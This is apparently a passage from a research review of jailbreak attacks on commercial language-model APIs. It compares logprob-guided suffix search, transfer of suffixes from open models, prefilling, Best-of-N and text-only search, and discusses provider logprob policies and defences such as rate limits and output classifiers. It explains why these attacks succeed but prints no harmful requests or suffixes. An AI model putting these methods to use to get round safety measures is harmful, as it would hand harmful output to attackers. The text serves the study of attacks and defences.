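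GPT-4.1 mini, released in 2025, appears to be the most recent commercial model with a published result for logprob-guided jailbreaks. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) reran PRS as a baseline for an attack that uses only the model's text output. They tested 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful if a judge model found harmful content in the response. The table gives ASR in percent.

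| Model | Before optimization | Search with logprobs | Search with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28 | 56 | 98 |

Logprobs doubled the success rate on GPT-4.1 mini but left it far below the rate on GPT-4 Turbo. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pushing directly for "Sure" triggered the newer model's defenses, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is their budget of 200 queries. If it also applied to the logprob search, the 56% greatly understates what PRS could do with its usual 10,000 iterations. The starting prompts came from the original PRS work and may also have suited older models better.

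Andriushchenko and colleagues had measured 28% on GPT-4 Turbo before any search, compared with 54% here. A difference in the judge, prompt or model version could explain the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model processes. An attack succeeded if the model carried out the hidden instruction, so the result did not depend on a judge's opinion of the response. Across 56 test cases, searching with logprobs raised the success rate from 23.2% without optimization to 76.8% on GPT-4o, and from 32.1% to 85.7% on GPT-4o mini. The text-only search succeeded in one fewer case on GPT-4o and one more on GPT-4o mini, so using logprobs gave no advantage over it.

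There is no known test of logprob-guided suffix search on a commercial model released in 2026. Work published that year either uses logprobs differently or avoids them on commercial models. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to imitate the preferences behind safety training, then used it in reverse to choose among the likely next tokens that an API listed. This attack uses no suffix and instead steers the target model's response as it is written. It succeeded on 18.7% of requests to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a success.

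Nurlanov and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models and transferred them to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred best, even though longer ones worked better on the model used for the search. The researchers suggest that longer suffixes overfit to details of that model, such as how it divides text into tokens.

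## What API providers disclose and what attackers can do without log-probabilities

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI return no logprobs for their strongest models, and Google seems to have stopped returning them with Gemini 3. An attacker therefore can't run PRS on these models the way Andriushchenko and colleagues did on GPT-4 Turbo. But suffixes optimized on open models sometimes work on commercial ones, and some searches need only the model's generated text.

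### Which models still return logprobs

Most of the newest models reason before they reply, and OpenAI's reasoning effort setting controls how much its models do so. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless the effort is "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. *Using GPT-6.2* lists logprobs as unsupported on both GPT-6.2 models. *Using GPT-5.2* allows them on GPT-5.2 only with reasoning off.

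Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets developers use Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. The service ignores requests for logprobs and always returns that field empty. xAI offers logprobs only on models older than Grok 4.20, according to its *Chat Completions* documentation.

The evidence on Google's newer models comes from its developer forum. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether the missing logprobs were a bug. Someone replied that the change was intended, but it is unclear whether they spoke for Google. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer reports that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned logprobs until the API began rejecting the requests. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, after the forum reply, so the reply doesn't show whether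 that model returns logprobs.

| Provider | Models | Logprobs | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | None | November 25, 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 25, 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | November 25, 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off | September 5, 2026 |
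| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | None | September 5, 2026 |
| Anthropic | All Claude models | None | November 24, 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 per token | July 16, 2025; a user reported it still working on August 26, 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3 series | None, according to the forum reply | August 26, 2026 |
| xAI | Models before Grok 4.20 | Up to 8 per token | October 24, 2026 |
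| xAI | Grok 4.20 and newer | None | October 24, 2026 |

Where OpenAI supports logprobs, its limit is 20 per token, according to Bump.sh's *Create chat completion*, a copy of the API reference. But in tests posted to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.2 returned the logprob of only the most likely token and failed with a server error when asked for two or more. An attacker trying to raise the probability of "Sure" would then have nothing to measure until "Sure" was already the most likely token. xAI's limit of eight is less restrictive, but a token missing from the list could still have a probability of up to 11.1%, compared with 4.8% for a list of 20.

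Reasoning would make suffix search harder even if the API returned logprobs. Let $z$ be the reasoning that a model writes before its reply. The probability that the reply starts with token $t$ is an average over everything the model might write there:

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(t \mid x, z).$$

If a model reasons before it answers, a returned logprob for "Sure" would depend on the reasoning the model happened to write in that query. Suppose a suffix leads the model to decide to comply in one run out of ten. The probability of "Sure" would then be near zero in about nine queries out of ten and near one in the other, so an attacker could learn little about the suffix from a single query. Each query would also require the model to generate all of its reasoning instead of one token.

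Attackers can avoid this problem with OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 models, which can run with reasoning off. A suffix found that way might stop working with reasoning on, because the model could consider the request before choosing the first word of its answer.

### Legitimate uses and model extraction

Developers use logprobs to gauge a model's confidence in its answer. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels a lukewarm restaurant review "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, a probability of about 98%. "Positive" gets 0.8% and "Negative" 0.4%. A developer can send a review to a person when the top two labels have similar probabilities, or accept only labels with a probability above 90%.

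Such a threshold is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Checking calibration also requires probabilities. Dong's other examples are autocomplete and systems that look up documents before answering, where a low average logprob can indicate that the documents didn't support the answer. Removing logprobs hurts these users. The developer whose requests Google's API began rejecting posted code for a classifier that requested five logprobs per token.

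Providers also have a reason to restrict logprobs that has nothing to do with jailbreaks, which is that they can expose part of the model. A language model computes its token scores by multiplying an internal state $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh.$$

Since $d$ is much smaller than the vocabulary, every list of scores lies in a space of $d$ dimensions. An attacker who collects more than $d$ complete lists can work out $d$ and recover $W$ up to an unknown linear transformation. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to show that the two small OpenAI models had internal states of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that extracting the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

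An attacker can't compute token gradients from the final layer alone, because they depend on every layer. Extracting that layer relied on logit bias, as GCQ and PAL did, so OpenAI's change to that setting made both extraction and suffix search harder. xAI now lists logit bias as unsupported, and Anthropic's compatibility service ignores it.

Extraction explains the 2024 changes, but it may not explain why newer models return no logprobs at all. OpenAI's guides and the reply on Google's forum give no reason for the omission. The trend is therefore poor evidence that providers consider logprob-guided jailbreaks a serious threat.

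### Transfer from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude

Claude's API exposed no log-probabilities in 2024 either, so Andriushchenko and colleagues sent Claude models prompts that PRS had found on GPT-4 Turbo. The prompts succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and 98% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. Because the prompts included the handwritten template, the successes can't be attributed to the suffixes alone.

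Sonnet and Opus are from the same company and model generation, yet the transfer attack worked every time on one and never on the other. An attacker evidently can't predict from the model family whether a transfer attack will work, but can find out with a few queries.

The researchers used prefilling on the Claude models where transfer failed. This API feature let the caller write the first words of the model's response. Combined with a template, prefilling reached a 100% attack success rate on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 2.1, though the Claude 2.1 result included many false positives. A suffix search may use thousands of queries trying to make a model begin its response with the target string, while prefilling inserts that string directly. Hiding logprobs therefore adds little protection if the API allows prefilling.

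### RAILS suffixes on GPT and Gemini

Nurlanov and colleagues optimized suffixes on several open models at once, without a template. For each request, they kept up to 20 suffixes that had worked on the open models and tried them on the commercial target. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one worked.

| Open models used in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
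|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3 | 51.2 | 14.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 70.7 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2 and Qwen | 78.0 | 14.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |

The headline results of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo did not all come from the same set of open models. The set that did best on the first two reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. If the test had 41 requests, as the percentages suggest, the difference between 12.2% and 22.0% is four requests.

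Allowing twenty tries per request also raises the success rates considerably. If every suffix independently had an 8.5% chance of working, twenty tries would produce the 82.9%, and a 1.2% chance would produce the 22.0%. Nurlanov and colleagues compare their results with GCG transfer attacks, which scored 53.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5% on Gemini and 19.5% on GPT-4 Turbo. The lead on GPT-4 Turbo is only 2.5 points, or about one request in a test of that size.

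The targeted GPT versions date from November 2023, and the Gemini and Claude models that researchers attacked by transfer came out no later than 2024. The results don't show how often the same methods would work on GPT-6.2 or a current Claude model.

### Combining models with different tokenizers

Adding Llama 2's and Qwen's token gradients entry by entry would be meaningless because the models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Llama 2's gradient has 32,000 entries at each position, while Qwen's has 151,643, and only 11% of Qwen's tokens also exist in Llama 2's vocabulary. The two models may also split the same suffix at different points, so the third token for one may not match the third for the other.

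A gradient-free search avoids this because it compares losses, and a loss is a single number whatever the vocabulary. RAILS changes the suffix, converts it to text and lets each model tokenize the text in its own way. It then minimizes the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}}(s) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{L}_j(\tau_j(s)),$$

where $s$ is the text, $\tau_j$ is the tokenizer of model $j$ and $\mathcal{L}_j$ is that model's loss. The weights shift during the search toward models that the suffix has not yet jailbroken.

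Nurlanov and colleagues consider it difficult for gradient methods to combine losses from several models. It is less convenient, but GCG uses gradients only to propose candidates, so an attacker could take proposals from one model's gradient and rank them by their total loss on all the models.

They also credit the different tokenizers for the improved transfer, but their results only partly support this. Adding Qwen to Llama 2 raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo by 9.7 points. However, the best result on GPT-4 Turbo came from replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3, whose vocabulary contains every token that GPT-4 uses. If the shared vocabulary were responsible, the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which uses GPT-4's tokenizer, should also have risen, but it fell from 82.9% to 61.0%.

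Their other evidence is that suffixes from several models keep more of their tokens when another model's tokenizer splits them. These suffixes keep 84.0% on average, compared with 81.1% for suffixes from one model. Most of that gap comes from comparisons with Baichuan2, which was neither a source nor a target in the transfer tests. Without Baichuan2, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%.

### Searching with text alone

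Without logprobs, an attacker could try to estimate the probability of "Sure" by sending the same prompt many times and counting. That is hopeless for an ordinary suffix search. Telling apart two probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a margin of two standard errors takes about

$$n \approx \frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

responses for each suffix. If a change raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, $n$ is about 12,000. A returned logprob would show the same improvement in one query, as a rise of 0.69, about ten times the noise that Hayase and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

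Text-only attacks work because they don't try to measure such small changes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes random superficial changes to a request and resends it until a judge finds a harmful response. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose predictably with the number of tries $N$, roughly following

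$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) \approx a N^{-b}.$$

With an exponent of $b = 0.3$, chosen for illustration, a success rate of 50% after 100 tries would grow to 84% after 10,000. The attack doesn't use information from failed tries, so the improvement comes only from trying more times.

The text-only search by Zhang, Ding and colleagues prompts the target model to describe its confidence in words, then uses these responses to guide the search, as a partial substitute for logprobs.

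| Attack | What it needs from the target | Target | Queries per request | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Logprobs | GPT-4 Turbo | Up to 10,000 per run | 96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text | GPT-4.1 mini | Up to 200 | 98 |
| Best-of-N | Text | GPT-4o | Up to 10,000 | 89 |
| Best-of-N | Text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 10,000 | 78 |
| RAILS transfer | Text | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Up to 20 | 82.9 |
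| RAILS transfer | Text | GPT-4 Turbo | Up to 20 | 22.0 |

The judges and requests differ, so the rates can't be used to rank the attacks. The query counts aren't directly comparable either, because PRS can stop each response after one token, whereas Best-of-N needs enough of a response for the judge to read.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. One of its methods was a search in which a language model suggests changes to promising prompts. Several kinds of attack, adapted to each defense, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations had mostly found rates near zero. These results concern added defenses rather than the safeguards of any particular commercial API, but they make it hard to rely on a defense tested only against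 attacks that need logprobs.

Hiding logprobs removes the most efficient way to improve a suffix step by step. This should help most on a model where templates and transferred suffixes fail and the attacker has to rely on small improvements. On GPT-4 Turbo, for example, RAILS transfer reached 22.0% while PRS with logprobs reached 96%, although PRS also had a template. However, Zhang and colleagues' search did at least as well with text as with logprobs on both GPT models they tested. Their result is the closest to a direct test, and it suggests that hiding logprobs gives little protection against an attacker who knows about text-only methods.

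### Rate limits and monitoring

A provider can also return logprobs but limit how often users can request them. A developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily cap on logprob requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash after three calls. At that rate, a PRS run of 10,000 iterations would take about nine years. A cap that low rules out nearly every legitimate use, but a somewhat higher cap could let a developer debug and still slow down a search from a single account.

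General query limits would hinder Best-of-N in the same way, and a provider should easily notice 10,000 variations of one harmful request. These limits would hardly affect a transfer attack such as RAILS, which scores between about 600,000 and a million candidate suffixes on the attacker's own computers, then sends the provider at most 20 prompts per harmful request.

Checking responses works against all of these attacks because it doesn't depend on how the attacker found the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that review output on cybersecurity and biology as the model writes it and can pause or block the response. OpenAI warns that they sometimes stop legitimate work. The company also asks developers to send a stable identifier for each end user, and xAI uses similar identifiers to trace policy violations to individual users rather than whole applications. Nurlanov and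 colleagues tested RAILS against the perplexity filter, but not against other filters or moderation systems that run alongside the model. There seems to be no published measurement of how often account monitoring stops a suffix search.
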